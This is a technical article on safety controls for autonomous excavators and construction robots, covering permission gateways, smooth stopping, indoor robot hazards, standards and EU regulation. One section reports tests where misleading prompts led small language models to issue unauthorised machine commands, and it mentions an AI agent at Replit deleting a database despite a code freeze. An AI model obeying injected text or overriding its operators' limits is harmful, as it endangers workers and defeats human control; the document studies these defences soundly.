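The researchers sent 552 invalid and 120 valid commands to 14 versions of the gateway. The invalid ones came from 23 types of attack, which included outdated permissions and altered requests. The full method let none of them through and accepted all 120 valid commands. The simpler versions did much worse:

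| What the gateway checks | Invalid commands it let through, of 552 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 504 |
| Mechanics only | 504 |
| Mission limits only | 240 |
| Mission limits and mechanics | 240 |
| Everything at approval, but only the lease's authenticity, expiry and single use at the start | 120 |
| Everything at approval and again at the start | 0 |

The remaining 48 commands could not cause an unauthorised start in any version. The mechanical check made no difference to these counts because the commands described motions that the excavator could perform. The check is still necessary because, in separate tests with an empty bucket, a gateway without it let the excavator break speed limits and enter a zone reserved for workers.

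A version that required the position to match exactly also blocked every invalid command, but it refused 24 valid ones because the bucket had moved 4 millimetres. Operators on a real site would probably soon switch off a gateway that refused a fifth of valid commands.

The researchers also ran an automated search that learned from the gateway's refusals, and it found no way through the full method in 5,120 attempts. These are good results for software, but they aren't a failure rate for a building site. The researchers chose the types of attack, so the results don't cover any types they didn't think of.

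### How the arm comes to rest

Once the motion has started, a monitor checks every 10 milliseconds whether the permission is still valid and the arm is within the tolerance. If either check fails, the monitor ends the permission and requests a stop. The excavator needs new permission before it can continue, so it can't resume an old command as the two haul trucks in Western Australia did.

The stop needs a path of its own, because the arm may be swinging with more than a tonne of soil. For each joint, the software computes a polynomial of the fifth degree:

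u(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³ + c₄t⁴ + c₅t⁵

Here u is the angle of the joint and t is the time since the stop began. Six conditions determine the six coefficients. Three make the stop begin with the angle, speed and acceleration that the joint was supposed to have at that moment, so the commands contain no sudden jump. The other three make the joint end at a chosen angle with zero speed and acceleration.

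To choose the final angle, the software uses the smoothest stop of a given duration T, the one with the least jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). From angle u₀, speed v and acceleration a, this stop ends at

u₀ + vT/2 + aT²/12

If the arm is swinging at a steady speed, a is zero and the arm turns through vT/2, half as far as it would have without braking. The braking starts gently, peaks at 1.5v/T halfway through and then eases off. If the machine's braking limit is A, the stop must last at least 1.5v/A, and the arm turns through at least 0.75v²/A. Constant braking at the limit would need only 0.5v²/A, so even the shortest smooth stop turns the arm 50% further.

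The software tries stop durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds, in steps of 0.05 seconds. It uses the first one for which 41 points along the path meet the limits for joints, cylinders, oil flow and acceleration. It found a suitable stop every time in the tests, but the method doesn't guarantee that it always will. A real excavator would also need a simpler stop for when no duration works, even if that stop spilled the load.

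The checks on the stop cover the machine's own limits but not its surroundings. Someone has to make sure the arm can complete its stop without hitting a lorry or a wall.

### Why the bucket curls back

If the supervisor closes the site while the bucket is emptying, the smoothest stop may leave the bucket tilted, with soil still sliding out. The software therefore adds up the boom, arm and bucket angles to get the bucket's tilt. If the bucket would end up more open than in its normal carrying position, the software changes the final angle so that the bucket curls back to that position.

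The researchers tested this in four simulated cases with different soils and digging depths. In each case, they closed the site at ten moments, from 0.8 to 17.3 seconds after the motion started. They tested the version without curl-back only at the four latest moments. The table gives the worst results, and its last two columns are for closures during the swing.

| Response to the closure | Most soil on the closed site | Swing back | Time to settle |
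|---|---|---|---|
| None, the motion continues | 1.23 m³ | – | – |
| Freeze the motion | 0.24 m³ | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Smooth stop without curl-back | 0.51 m³ | Not given | Not given |
| Smooth stop with curl-back (full method) | 0.33 m³ | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

When the site closed before the bucket began to empty, the full method put no soil on it at all. The 0.33 cubic metres come from closures during the dump, and much of that soil had probably left the bucket already. With the full method, at most 0.12 cubic metres fell out during the stop itself, which leaves about 0.21. The same subtraction gives 0.22 for each of the other two stops. (These are differences between worst cases, which may come from different runs, but their agreement is reassuring.)

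Stopping an excavator cannot bring back soil that is already in the air. Similarly, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that what revoking a software permission can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed.

The remainder is also dangerous. If the largest load by volume was also the heaviest, the soil weighed about 1,400 kilograms per cubic metre, so 0.33 cubic metres would weigh roughly 460 kilograms, which could easily kill someone standing on the heap. The method therefore protects people much better before the bucket opens than afterwards. A sensible addition would be a sensor that confirms nobody is on the heap just before the bucket tips.

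### Freezing the motion

Freezing the motion spilled the least soil because it immediately commands the bucket to stop opening. With the smooth stop, the bucket has to slow down before it can reverse, so it keeps opening for a moment.

Freezing the command causes a problem with the swing because several tonnes of steel and soil can't stop instantly. The upper part of the machine overshoots, and the controller pulls it back with full force. In the simulation, the swing drive stayed at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the arm swung back by as much as 24.9 degrees. At a reach of 10.725 metres, that is a sideways movement of 4.7 metres, in a direction that a person nearby wouldn't expect. With the full method, the drive used only 74 percent of its normal maximum torque.

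Each type of stop has an advantage in one phase, so a developer could try to combine them in software that stops the swing smoothly and freezes only the bucket when it is emptying. The preprint doesn't test this combination, which would need its own tests because a sudden stop of the bucket could shake soil loose or strain the cylinder.

### The stopping arc in metres

The planned stop took the arm through as much as 33 degrees, or 0.576 radians. The length of the arc is the reach multiplied by the angle in radians:

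| Reach from the centre of rotation | Length of a 33° arc |
|---|---|
| 4.04 m (arm folded in) | 2.3 m |
| 8 m | 4.6 m |
| 10.725 m (maximum) | 6.2 m |

The first and last values are from Develon. An excavator usually carries its load with the arm partly folded, so the middle row is a reasonable guide, though the simulated excavator may differ slightly from the machine in the brochure.

The arc also indicates the arm's speed. The swing's acceleration limit was about 0.3 radians per second squared. If the arm was swinging steadily, the formula 0.75v²/A gives a speed of about 0.48 radians per second for a 33-degree arc, a little less than half of the real machine's maximum of 9.88 revolutions per minute. From the maximum speed, the same smooth stop would take the arm through about 150 degrees. To shorten that arc, developers would have to allow harder braking or limit the swing speed.

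*IL-ACT* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another controller for a 30-ton excavator, which keeps the stopping distance short by capping the swing at 0.6 degrees per second. By the paper's formula, the arm then needs about a third of a degree to stop, which is 6 centimetres at full reach. But a quarter turn would take two and a half minutes, which is too slow for loading lorries.

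A stop gentle enough to keep the soil in the bucket is too slow for an emergency. At full reach, the bucket takes two seconds to stop and travels 6.2 metres, while a person walking towards it covers more than 3 metres. With half a metre of margin, the excavator would have to detect the person about 10 metres from the bucket, even if the software reacted instantly.

The excavator therefore needs both a smooth stop and a hard stop. If the supervisor closes a heap that nobody has entered yet, the smooth stop is right. If a person is about to walk into the bucket's path, the arm has to brake as hard as the machine safely can, even if it spills some soil, which is usually the lesser harm. The separate safety function should trigger the hard stop without waiting for the software that computes the smooth one.

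### Holding the load afterwards

After the stop, the excavator holds the bucket in the air until the site reopens. In the simulation, the site reopened 26 seconds after the motion began, and the software then generated a new dump and obtained a new permission. All 96 runs in which the monitor stopped a motion ended with a successful dump after the site reopened.

A real site may stay closed for an hour, and a bucket held up by oil pressure can slowly sink. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, gives an example of a better fallback, in which a robot carrying a mug sets it down before stopping if a suitable surface is within reach. An excavator's supervisor could likewise use the mission contract to approve a second place for the load. If the first place closes, the excavator would stop, get a new lease and put the soil in the second place. The second place would have to stay empty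 throughout the work, which is a minor inconvenience on a large site but may be impossible in a street.

### From the simulator to a real excavator

All of these results come from simulation. The simulated soil could be cut, scooped up and spilled, and it could slide down a heap, but it was fairly loose. Wet clay may stick to the bucket and then fall off in one lump, including during the stop. When the tests were repeated without a load in a second simulator, the path of the bucket differed by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. This shows that both programs solved the same equations in the same way, but not that the equations describe an excavator with worn bearings and cold oil.

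The most serious simplification is that the researchers paused the machine while the software computed the stop. The median computation took 142 milliseconds, during which a real arm would keep moving. At full reach and the speed estimated above, the bucket would travel about 0.7 metres in that time, so the computed stop would begin from a position the arm had already left.

The software could probably avoid this delay by computing the stops in advance, since the lease already fixes the exact motion. For an 18-second motion with one stop for every tenth of a second, 180 computations at the median time would take about 26 seconds, and the excavator could dig in the meantime. The developer would still have to guarantee a maximum delay. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) states that every monitored condition needs a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and someone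 responsible for confirming or resolving the event. The excavator method specifies most of these, but its deadline includes a computing time for which the preprint gives no upper limit.

The 10-millisecond check also helps only once the closure has reached the excavator's computer. If the supervisor presses "close" on a tablet while the radio link is down, the monitor still finds a valid permission. Permissions in this method expire, so a contractor could set them to last only a second or two and renew them constantly over the radio. Losing the link would then stop the arm automatically. A shorter period gives better protection but causes more unnecessary stops on a site with poor reception.

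The method also assumes that the sensors, the clock, the motion software, the gateway and the supervisor are trustworthy. If the supervisor enters the wrong coordinates for the heap, the gateway will enforce the wrong location, as with the drill rig in Western Australia. The loaded tests assumed that the tracks stayed still. If the ground gave way and the whole machine turned by 5 degrees, the load could land almost a metre off target at full reach, even with every joint at the correct angle.

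Related work from Tampere University shows that tests on heavy hardware are feasible. In *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025) tested a different safety layer on a real 6,000-kilogram wheeled robot. A neural network drives the robot under normal conditions. If a disturbance makes its control too inaccurate, a more robust but less precise controller takes over, and the system shuts down only if that isn't enough. This layer handles disturbances, not withdrawn permissions, but an excavator could use the same order of responses when its arm begins to leave the planned path.

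### What the language models did

Despite the preprint's title, no language model directed the loaded digging. The researchers used scripted proposals for those tests so that every gateway received the same ones, which makes the comparison fair. They tested two language models separately, without simulating the digging. Both were versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

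Each model received 30 ordinary prompts and 30 that contained misleading text. Without a gateway, at least 29 of the 30 misleading prompts led to an unauthorised command. The full method blocked all of these commands and accepted all 30 ordinary ones. The simpler gateway that checked the mission limits and the mechanics did the same, so this test provides no evidence that the lease helps. The evidence for the lease comes from the tests in which permissions changed after approval.

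A larger model would probably follow misleading text less often. The gateway should still work with one, because it doesn't depend on why a command is wrong. But it can't check whether an authorised command is wise. If the contract allows dumping anywhere on a strip beside a trench, an LLM could put every load at the edge until the trench wall collapsed, and the gateway would allow each dump. The supervisor could add a limit on the weight near the edge, but only if someone had thought of that hazard first.

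### A comparable safety layer for a crew of robots

In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar division of labour on smaller robots. An LLM proposes a plan from a list of skills, and a conventional program, the orchestrator, checks each step just before it starts. The orchestrator verifies that the robot has the skill and is in a suitable state, that the step is next in the plan, that the destination is the one the user asked for, and that any value the plan needs from another robot is available.

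Their experiment separates the effect of telling an LLM the rules from the effect of enforcing them. In a simulated mission, a drone looked for a victim and a ground robot drove to the victim's location. The researchers ran 20 scenarios, eight of them with faults such as an unavailable robot or a missing position. With no list of skills, 53 percent of the steps that reached the robots were invalid. Putting the list in the LLM's prompt reduced this to 23 percent, and adding the rules on the order of steps made no further difference. With the same prompt plus checks by the orchestrator, it fell to zero.

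The list of skills clearly reduced the share of invalid steps, but the rules in the prompt didn't reduce it further. Similarly, a code freeze written in capital letters didn't protect the database at Replit. Without the orchestrator, the LLM's invalid steps reached the robots in all eight fault scenarios, and a robot moved in six of them.

Giving the LLM more information also changed the kind of mistake it made. When a user asked for delivery to a place that didn't exist, an LLM with little information invented a skill, which is easy to detect. A better-informed LLM substituted a real destination that the user hadn't asked for. Similarly, an excavator's LLM could find the north heap closed and choose the south heap, where the contract also allows dumping. The orchestrator prevents such substitutions by comparing the destination with the user's request. The excavator's gateway would catch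 a substitution made after approval, but the supervisor would have to notice one in the original proposal.

The orchestrator's weakness is that it checks only before each step. Liu and colleagues leave failures during an authorised step, such as a dropped object, to other parts of the system. In the excavator simulations, an excavator with a gateway that checked only before each step finished its dump after the site closed, putting the full 1.23 cubic metres there. The best arrangement would probably compare the destination with the original request before the motion and monitor the permission during it.

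The robot study included two hardware trials. In one, a humanoid handed a red cube to a person nearby. In the other, it loaded the cube onto a four-legged robot, which carried it across the room. Both trials succeeded, which shows that the system can work, but two trials are too few to tell us much about how often it fails. In simulation, the orchestrator blocked all eight faults, but the researchers' 95 percent interval for the share of such faults it blocks extends down to 68 percent.

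Both methods depend on people writing the rules in advance. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives part of this work to a second LLM, which turns general rules, such as not harming people, into specific restrictions for the robot's surroundings. A conventional program then enforces these restrictions. The second LLM never receives the user's instructions, so misleading instructions can't influence it directly. In simulated and physical tests with hostile instructions, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from over 92 percent to under 3 percent.

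This could help with hazards that the supervisor forgot, like the soil at the edge of the trench. But the remaining failures occurred when the second LLM missed a restriction, and the method needs an accurate model of the surroundings. Ravichandran and colleagues also note that their type of rule may be unsuitable where safety depends critically on the physics of the motion, as it does with a swinging load. On an excavator, the second LLM should therefore only be able to add restrictions to the supervisor's contract, not remove them.

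## Robots working among people inside buildings

The smaller robots that drill ceilings, carry materials or inspect work inside buildings have to operate near people. An excavator that stops for anyone within reach of its arm needs several hundred square metres to itself, but a corridor in a half-finished building may be 2 metres wide. Electricians, plasterers and deliveries all have to get through it, so contractors can rarely close it for long.

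A light, slow robot usually does less harm in a collision than an excavator would. But much of its work remains in the building, and a badly drilled hole can injure someone years later.

### The Montreal study

In 2021, Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal made an early attempt to plan for such robots. In *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, they assessed a Jackal, a small Clearpath rover, for a building site run by the contractor Pomerleau. Pomerleau chose the Jackal because it is robust and can carry a large research payload.

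The method has four steps. In planning, the team establishes why it wants a robot, what the law requires and how the work will change. It then collects data by surveying and interviewing the workers involved, visiting the site and taking photographs. For the risk assessment, it describes the robot and its surroundings, lists everything that could cause harm, and scores each hazard for severity, exposure, probability and the chance of avoiding harm. It uses a flow chart to convert the four scores into an index from 1 to 6. The last step is mitigation. The team then scores the hazards again, because a new safeguard can create a new hazard.

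The published table has 14 hazards, including these:

| Hazard | Index before | Main measure | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hits someone or something | 5 | Obstacle sensors and a safety distance | 1 |
| A vehicle or worker crushes the robot | 6 | Traffic lanes for the robot | 1 |
| A mechanical or electrical part fails | 6 | Preventive maintenance | 1 |
| The battery runs low | 5 | Charging or changing it in advance | 1 |
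| The robot tips over | 3 | A suitable floor without openings | 1 |
| People arrive from all directions | 2 | A plan for pedestrian traffic | 1 |

The scores need checking before anyone reuses them. A low battery and equipment left on the ground have identical scores for all four factors, but one has an index of 5 and the other has 2. The table also mixes harm to people with harm to the robot, so a crushed rover ranks above a collision. A contractor who followed the ranking would give charging the battery the same priority as keeping the robot from hitting someone.

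The "after" column is also optimistic. Maintenance makes a failure rarer but doesn't protect anyone standing in the way when a part fails. Belzile and colleagues describe expert validation and a case study but publish no operating hours, near misses or stopping distances, so readers can't check whether the risks fell to 1.

The table lists tipping over as a minor-injury hazard, which may be right on a closed floor. But a 20-kilogram robot that falls 3 metres through an opening lands with about 590 joules of energy, the same as a 2-kilogram hammer dropped from 30 metres. Tipping over therefore needs the higher severity score where people work below.

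The study's eight-step deployment plan is less dated. Before the rover starts, the team shows it to the workers and supervisors, presents it to Quebec's workplace-safety regulator, informs the unions, maps the site and rehearses risky situations there. Workers then report on the safeguards while the rover operates. On a site where new subcontractors arrive every week, the team has to repeat the introduction for each new crew.

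Later research has covered more hazards, with CPWR, an American centre for construction research and training, identifying 40 in a report on people working with robots, drones and exoskeletons, according to Safety+Health's *Construction safety report looks at hazard prevention for human-robot interactions*. Shimizu, a large Japanese contractor, is testing newer machines, including both humanoid robots that patrol sites with cameras and robotic arms that learned to paint by imitating people (Nikkan Kensetsu Kogyo Shimbun's *Shimizu Corp. to Full-Scale Implementation of Physical AI* (2026)).

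### What ISO 10218 leaves out

The first step in the Montreal plan is to comply with ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, and with an American standard for industrial mobile robots. ISO published a thorough revision of ISO 10218 in 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the old edition required just a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* also lists new cybersecurity requirements and two classes of robot with different functional-safety requirements.

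The revision doesn't address the hazards of moving around on a mobile platform, which are the main problem for building sites. Part 1, which treats the robot as an incomplete machine, excludes them (ISO (2025)), and so does Part 2, which covers the finished application (ISO (2025)). If someone mounts an industrial arm on tracks to drill ceilings, the standard helps with the arm but not with the risk of the tracks rolling over the edge of a slab. The standard also excludes hazards from processing materials, which presumably include concrete dust.

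In *Study on Risk Reduction Process and Safety Designing for Construction Robots* (2002), Ikeda, Shimizu and colleagues pointed out that the standards for industrial robots with a fixed range of movement didn't suit mobile robots, because fixed guards can't enclose them.

The floor, lighting and power supply keep changing on a building site, whereas in a factory engineers can set them up before the robot arrives. A materials robot that Takenaka, a Japanese building contractor, developed with two other firms has a laser scanner on top that detects objects across 270 degrees in front. If the scanner measures only in a single horizontal plane at that height, it can detect a standing person but not a hole in the floor, so the robot would also need a sensor that points downwards. Covers over openings would have to carry the robot's weight.

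Silica dust from concrete blinds scanners and damages the lungs of anyone nearby. A factory can install permanent dust extraction, but a mobile drill has to bring its own. If an electrician disconnects a temporary supply board, the Wi-Fi access point may go off along with the lights. A robot that stops wherever it loses its connection could then block the escape route.

Factories usually have one employer who can train everyone and discipline people who ignore the rules. On a building site, the firm operating a drilling robot can't give orders to another firm's plasterers. The main contractor therefore has to agree on the robot's route and working hours with every trade, and someone has to tell the people who weren't at the meeting where this was agreed. Takenaka's materials robot can work during breaks and at night, when few people are present, which helps as long as anyone still there,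 such as a security guard, knows about it.

### Passing a robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It takes one second to stop and travels just under 0.4 metres in that time, while a person walking towards it covers 1.6 metres. The robot therefore has to start reacting when the person is about 2 metres away, so in a corridor 2 metres wide it would stop every time anyone walked past.

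The factory standards offer another method, called power and force limiting, in which contact is allowed but mustn't be strong enough to injure. Slowing down helps a great deal because the energy of a moving robot is

E = ½mv²

A hypothetical 200-kilogram robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has 25 joules of kinetic energy, and about 6 joules at half that speed. But if the robot pins someone against a wall, the force of its motors matters more than its kinetic energy, so the robot has to limit that force and let the person get free.

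Contact limits also depend on what the robot carries. A projecting steel pipe may injure someone at a speed at which a rounded plastic cover would not. Construction Briefing's *How hard should construction robots be allowed to hit human workers?* describes a study of such limits that found an "urgent" need for safety guidelines for open construction sites.

### The missing standard for construction robots

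As of October 2026, there appears to be no international safety standard specifically for construction robots that work inside buildings. Harper (2022), in *Perspectives on Functional Safety Assurance of Construction Robots and their Human-Robot Interaction*, reported that no safety standards existed specifically for construction robots. That was fair for robots inside buildings, but ISO 17757 already covered driverless earth-moving machines.

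The most relevant document is a set of safety guidelines for robots on building sites, published by the Japan Federation of Construction Contractors in June 2025. The guidelines sort robots into classes by potential risk, set a review process for each class and explain who is responsible for what. The risk assessment follows ISO 12100. Because the guidelines come from a trade body, contractors elsewhere have no duty to follow them, but they are a better starting point than a standard written for factories.

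The other projects are unfinished or narrower:

- ASTM, an American standards body, started a group on robots for "additive construction", mainly large-scale 3D printing (ASTM's *Task Group for Additive Construction Robot Safety* (2025)). Its first guide is still a draft roadmap.
- A proposed standard, ISO 26058-1, would cover industrial mobile robots and so address the movement that ISO 10218 leaves out. According to the notice from MTA, a British manufacturing association, it excludes remote-controlled machines, which could rule out a robot that an operator steers from one drilling position to the next.
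- ISO 25874 would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. ISO still had it as a working draft in April 2026.

Harper recommends adapting existing standards and writing a safety case for each project until a suitable standard exists. He also recommends a hazard analysis that begins with the robot's surroundings. The analysts list everything the robot could encounter, whether or not it relates to the task, and work out what the robot must do to avoid harm. In the corridor, the list might include a floor opening, a door that swings outwards, a trailing cable and a plasterer on a ladder. An analysis that started from the robot's functions could easily miss the ladder, because the robot has no task there.

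Harper also asks whether the factory rule that a robot should stop when there is a problem still applies in construction. One reason to doubt it is that a stopped robot can block an escape route. Another is that the robot may already have damaged the concrete by the time anyone presses the stop button.

### Defects that remain in the building

A drilling robot can damage a slab without coming near a person. Suppose the slab has 10-millimetre steel bars every 150 millimetres in both directions, and nobody has checked where they are. A 12-millimetre hole touches a bar if its centre is within 11 millimetres of the bar's centre. If the hole is deep enough to reach both layers, the chance of hitting steel is

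1 − (1 − 22/150)² ≈ 27 percent

The robot in the next example drills 500 overhead holes a day, according to its maker. At that rate, about 136 of them would hit a bar.

Many hammer drills stall on reinforcing steel, but a bit that cuts through a bar weakens the slab. A strip one metre wide contains six or seven bars in each direction, so cutting one removes about 15 percent of the steel that resists bending there. Some slabs instead contain steel cables under high tension. Cutting one can injure people immediately, and the damage is much harder to repair.

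Weak anchors are less visible. An anchor is the fastener that goes into the hole and carries a pipe or a cable tray. If it fails by pulling out a cone of concrete, its strength depends roughly on its depth h:

N ∝ h^1.5

An anchor set 40 millimetres deep instead of 50 loses about 28 percent of its strength. Dust left in the hole can also weaken it, especially if glue holds the anchor. A pipe hung from weakened anchors may hold while it is empty and fall after someone fills it with water. When one anchor in a row fails, the two next to it may each have to carry 50 percent more load, so they can fail too.

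People also drill bad holes, but a robot can repeat the same mistake very consistently. If someone enters the wrong depth in the morning, the robot may have drilled 500 holes too shallow by evening, and an emergency stop would only limit the number of bad holes.

### Checks for a ceiling-drilling robot

The tool maker Hilti sells the Jaibot, a semi-autonomous robot that drills anchor holes in ceilings. Its documentation shows which checks the procedure already includes and where a contractor has to add more.

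According to Hilti's *Jaibot semi-autonomous drilling robot*, the user uploads the design data, imports the job file on a tablet and positions the robot with a total station, a surveying instrument that measures angles and distances. The instrument can determine its own position from control points on the site, and Hilti tells users to look for columns or walls that could block the instrument's view of the robot's arm. An angular error of 0.2 degrees shifts a hole 20 metres from the instrument by 7 centimetres. Before drilling the first hole, the operator should therefore measure a control point not used to set up the instrument and compare the result with the drawing.

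The robot can also scan its path for obstacles such as pipe runs and beams. Detecting steel inside the concrete usually requires a different instrument, such as ground-penetrating radar. Someone has to scan the slab, mark the bars and cables in the drilling plan, and get an engineer to approve the holes near them. The plan also has to be the current revision.

Before starting, the operator tests each control, looks for damage, checks that the floor is strong enough and makes sure nobody is within 2 metres (Hilti). A person walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses those 2 metres in 1.25 seconds, so an operator watching the drill bit may not press the emergency stop in time. Hilti also warns that fragments can cause injuries beyond the immediate work area. In a busy corridor, barrier tape and a second person to keep passers-by away would be sensible, and the closed area can move with the robot.

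On slopes of more than 5 degrees, the operator has to retract the robot's mast and drive at the slowest speed, and the robot may not cross ledges higher than 15 centimetres or drive on slippery surfaces (Hilti). A supervisor can check most of these limits with a tape measure and a spirit level. Only operators trained by Hilti may run the robot, but the customer is responsible for moving it safely around the site.

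If the drill hits reinforcement, the operator can skip the hole, according to Construction Junkie's *Hilti Unveils Semi-Autonomous Overhead Drilling Robot Called Jaibot* (2020). That is reasonable for an isolated hit, but if three of the first 20 holes hit steel where the scan showed none, the whole plan has probably shifted, and the operator should stop until someone finds out why. Skipping a hole also leaves a pipe with one fewer support, so an engineer has to decide where the replacement goes.

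An updated drilling robot maps corrugated metal ceilings and adapts the planned drilling to them, according to Heavy Equipment Guide's *Drill on corrugated metal deck ceilings and concrete walls*. This corrects the plan where it differs from the building, but the new hole may be closer to a cable than the one the engineer approved. The software needs a limit on how far it may move a hole and a list of places where it may not drill.

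After drilling, the Jaibot robot marks what each hole is for and sends a "job complete" signal (Hilti's *Jaibot saves workers shoulders*). The signal means that drilling is finished, but it doesn't show that the anchors will hold. Someone should measure the first few holes before the robot continues, to quickly catch any wrong setting that would affect every hole. Finding occasional defects requires testing a random sample of anchors. If 5 percent of the anchors are weak, pull-testing five of them has only a 23 percent chance of including a weak one, and it takes 59 tests to raise that chance to 95 percent.

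These tests have to happen before another crew closes the ceiling. The results should be stored with each hole's number, the drill's settings and the plan version, so that the contractor can find the other holes from the same batch if an anchor fails later.

### Takenaka's shared platform

A contractor with several kinds of robot would rather not run a separate control system for each. Takenaka has worked on a shared platform since at least 2021. *建設 DX 実現に向けた取組み* (内藤, 2021), an article by a Takenaka employee, describes remote monitoring and control of robots across Japan, route planning from the digital building model, and a link to the building's lifts. Cleaning robots had previously needed cones, poles or magnetic tape to find their way, and crews had to keep moving these markers as the site changed.

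The building model shows the design, but on a given morning a wall may be missing or a floor still wet. Takenaka (竹中工務店) and two partners therefore developed a system that adds the day's work locations, deliveries and no-entry zones, each with a start and end time (竹中工務店, *空間 IDを活用した建設現場ロボット運用システムを開発*, 2025). A robot's own laser map can't supply this information, because a no-entry zone may appear on it as free floor. The partners report that the system cut staff working time by about 30 percent in a trial with a four-legged patrol robot, and they aim for practical use in 2027. They give no figures for blocked routes or near misses.

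In September 2025, Takenaka and five other companies announced an open platform for robots from different makers, including machines that carry materials, spray fireproofing, survey and clean. It is a research project, with a standard interface for operating all of them and a virtual copy of the site for testing their movements. The standard interface will save work, but the platform still has to hold separate safety information for each machine:

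| What the platform needs to know | Why it differs between robots |
|---|---|
| Where the robot can go | A four-legged robot climbs stairs, the Jaibot can't, and Takenaka's 2021 drone needed openings 1.5 metres wide |
| How much space to keep clear | A drill throws fragments, and a sprayer's mist can drift |
| What its sensors can miss | A scanner in one plane may not detect a hole in the floor |
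| What "stop" does | A cleaning robot can stand still, but a drone has to hover or land |
| What it does without a connection | Some robots can finish a movement safely, others have to stop at once |
| Its current load, tool and software | Stopping tests apply only to the configuration that people tested |

The "stop" row is the easiest to get wrong because a single on-screen button looks as if it does the same thing on every robot. A spraying robot that stops its wheels before its pump would keep spraying the same spot and anyone who walked into it. Each robot's maker therefore has to define what the shared command does, and the contractor has to test it on every model and again after each update.

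The platform also has to prevent conflicts between robots that are each safe on their own. A materials robot waiting for a lift could trap a cleaning robot behind it in the only escape route. Reserving the corridor for one robot at a time would avoid this, provided the reservation ends only when the robot has left. ISO has started a series of standards on how multiple robots exchange data with a building's infrastructure, but the first part was still a new project in November 2025.

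Under central control, one network fault or faulty update can affect every robot in the building at once. Each robot therefore needs its own system for detecting people and stopping, one that the central platform can't switch off. A drone also needs enough battery to land by itself when the network fails, because it can't stay in the air until the connection is restored.

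## The EU Machinery Regulation and responsibility when no operator is present

ISO standards and Japan's safety rules bind a contractor only if a contract or another law makes them binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, will instead apply directly in every member state from 20 January 2027. It sets safety requirements that excavators, haul trucks, drilling robots and other machines must meet before anyone sells them or puts them to work.

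The regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Lawmakers have amended it twice, in 2024 to add emergency procedures for crisis goods and in July 2026 to change how it deals with artificial intelligence. Its starting date is still 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (August 2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks. Machines that lawfully reached the market before then may stay on sale.

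The manufacturer must assess the risks, much as under ISO 12100, and reduce them. It then documents the design, completes a conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that the machine meets the requirements), signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For an ordinary excavator, the manufacturer may do the whole conformity assessment itself.

### What the supervisor must see and do

The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". So an excavator that digs by itself but relies on a remote operator to spot people doesn't fit the definition.

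Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, a remote link through which a person receives information and gives a few orders. The regulation sets these conditions for it:

- The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, moving and positioning itself in its working area.
- The link must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention, including ones that are about to happen.
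- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- These orders may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working.

The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function isn't active. An excavator that loses its link to the supervisor therefore has to stop, even if its own sensors would let it keep digging safely. The regulation doesn't define "active", so a logged-in screen in an empty room might count. A manufacturer could prevent this by making the supervisor answer a prompt every few minutes and stopping the machine if nobody answers.

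A machine can run without a supervisory function only if that function is shown not to be relevant to it. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers, describes a supervisor as a "possibility". That reading may suit a small machine in a fenced field, but it is much harder to defend on a construction site, where rain, soft ground or a badly parked lorry can require a person to intervene.

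The sensible design is to always let the supervisor stop the machine, and to block only starting and moving when the supervisor can't see it. The regulation requires that the emergency stop work at all times and that nothing impede stopping. Read literally, though, its condition about seeing the machine would disable the supervisor's stop button when the camera fails, which is when the supervisor may need it most.

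The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, but it requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration. A controller with 25 trucks, as in Western Australia, would struggle to keep a complete view of each. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself when it carries out a supervisor's order, so a start command can't override the person detector.

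### An enclosed zone or detection of people

An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or detect any person, domestic animal or obstacle nearby that could create a risk. If the risk assessment shows that one measure isn't enough, the machine needs both. Europe requires detection when there is no enclosure, while Japan's rules only recommend considering it. An excavator without barriers, such as Bedrock Robotics', could therefore be legal in Europe if its detection were good enough.

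The regulation sets no detection distance or miss rate, and no detector finds literally "any" person. Where current technology can't meet a requirement, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. A notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to assess products, would therefore have to judge whether, for example, one miss in 10,000 approaches is acceptable, and two such bodies could disagree.

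The rules on restarting are looser than those in ISO 17757, which require an operator to intervene after a remote or all-machine stop. In automatic mode, a machine may restart by itself after a stoppage if this doesn't create a hazardous situation. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. The machine also must not start unexpectedly when a lost network connection returns, which is the right rule for a truck like the one that reversed at Christmas Creek.

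### Safety components that learn

The strictest form of assessment applies to a short list of products. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such a system built in, though only the system needs the stricter assessment. For an excavator with a built-in safety system that learns to detect people, this means assessing the detection system but not the rest of the machine at the stricter level.

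| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary excavator | The manufacturer |
| Person detector with fixed logic, sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, otherwise a notified body |
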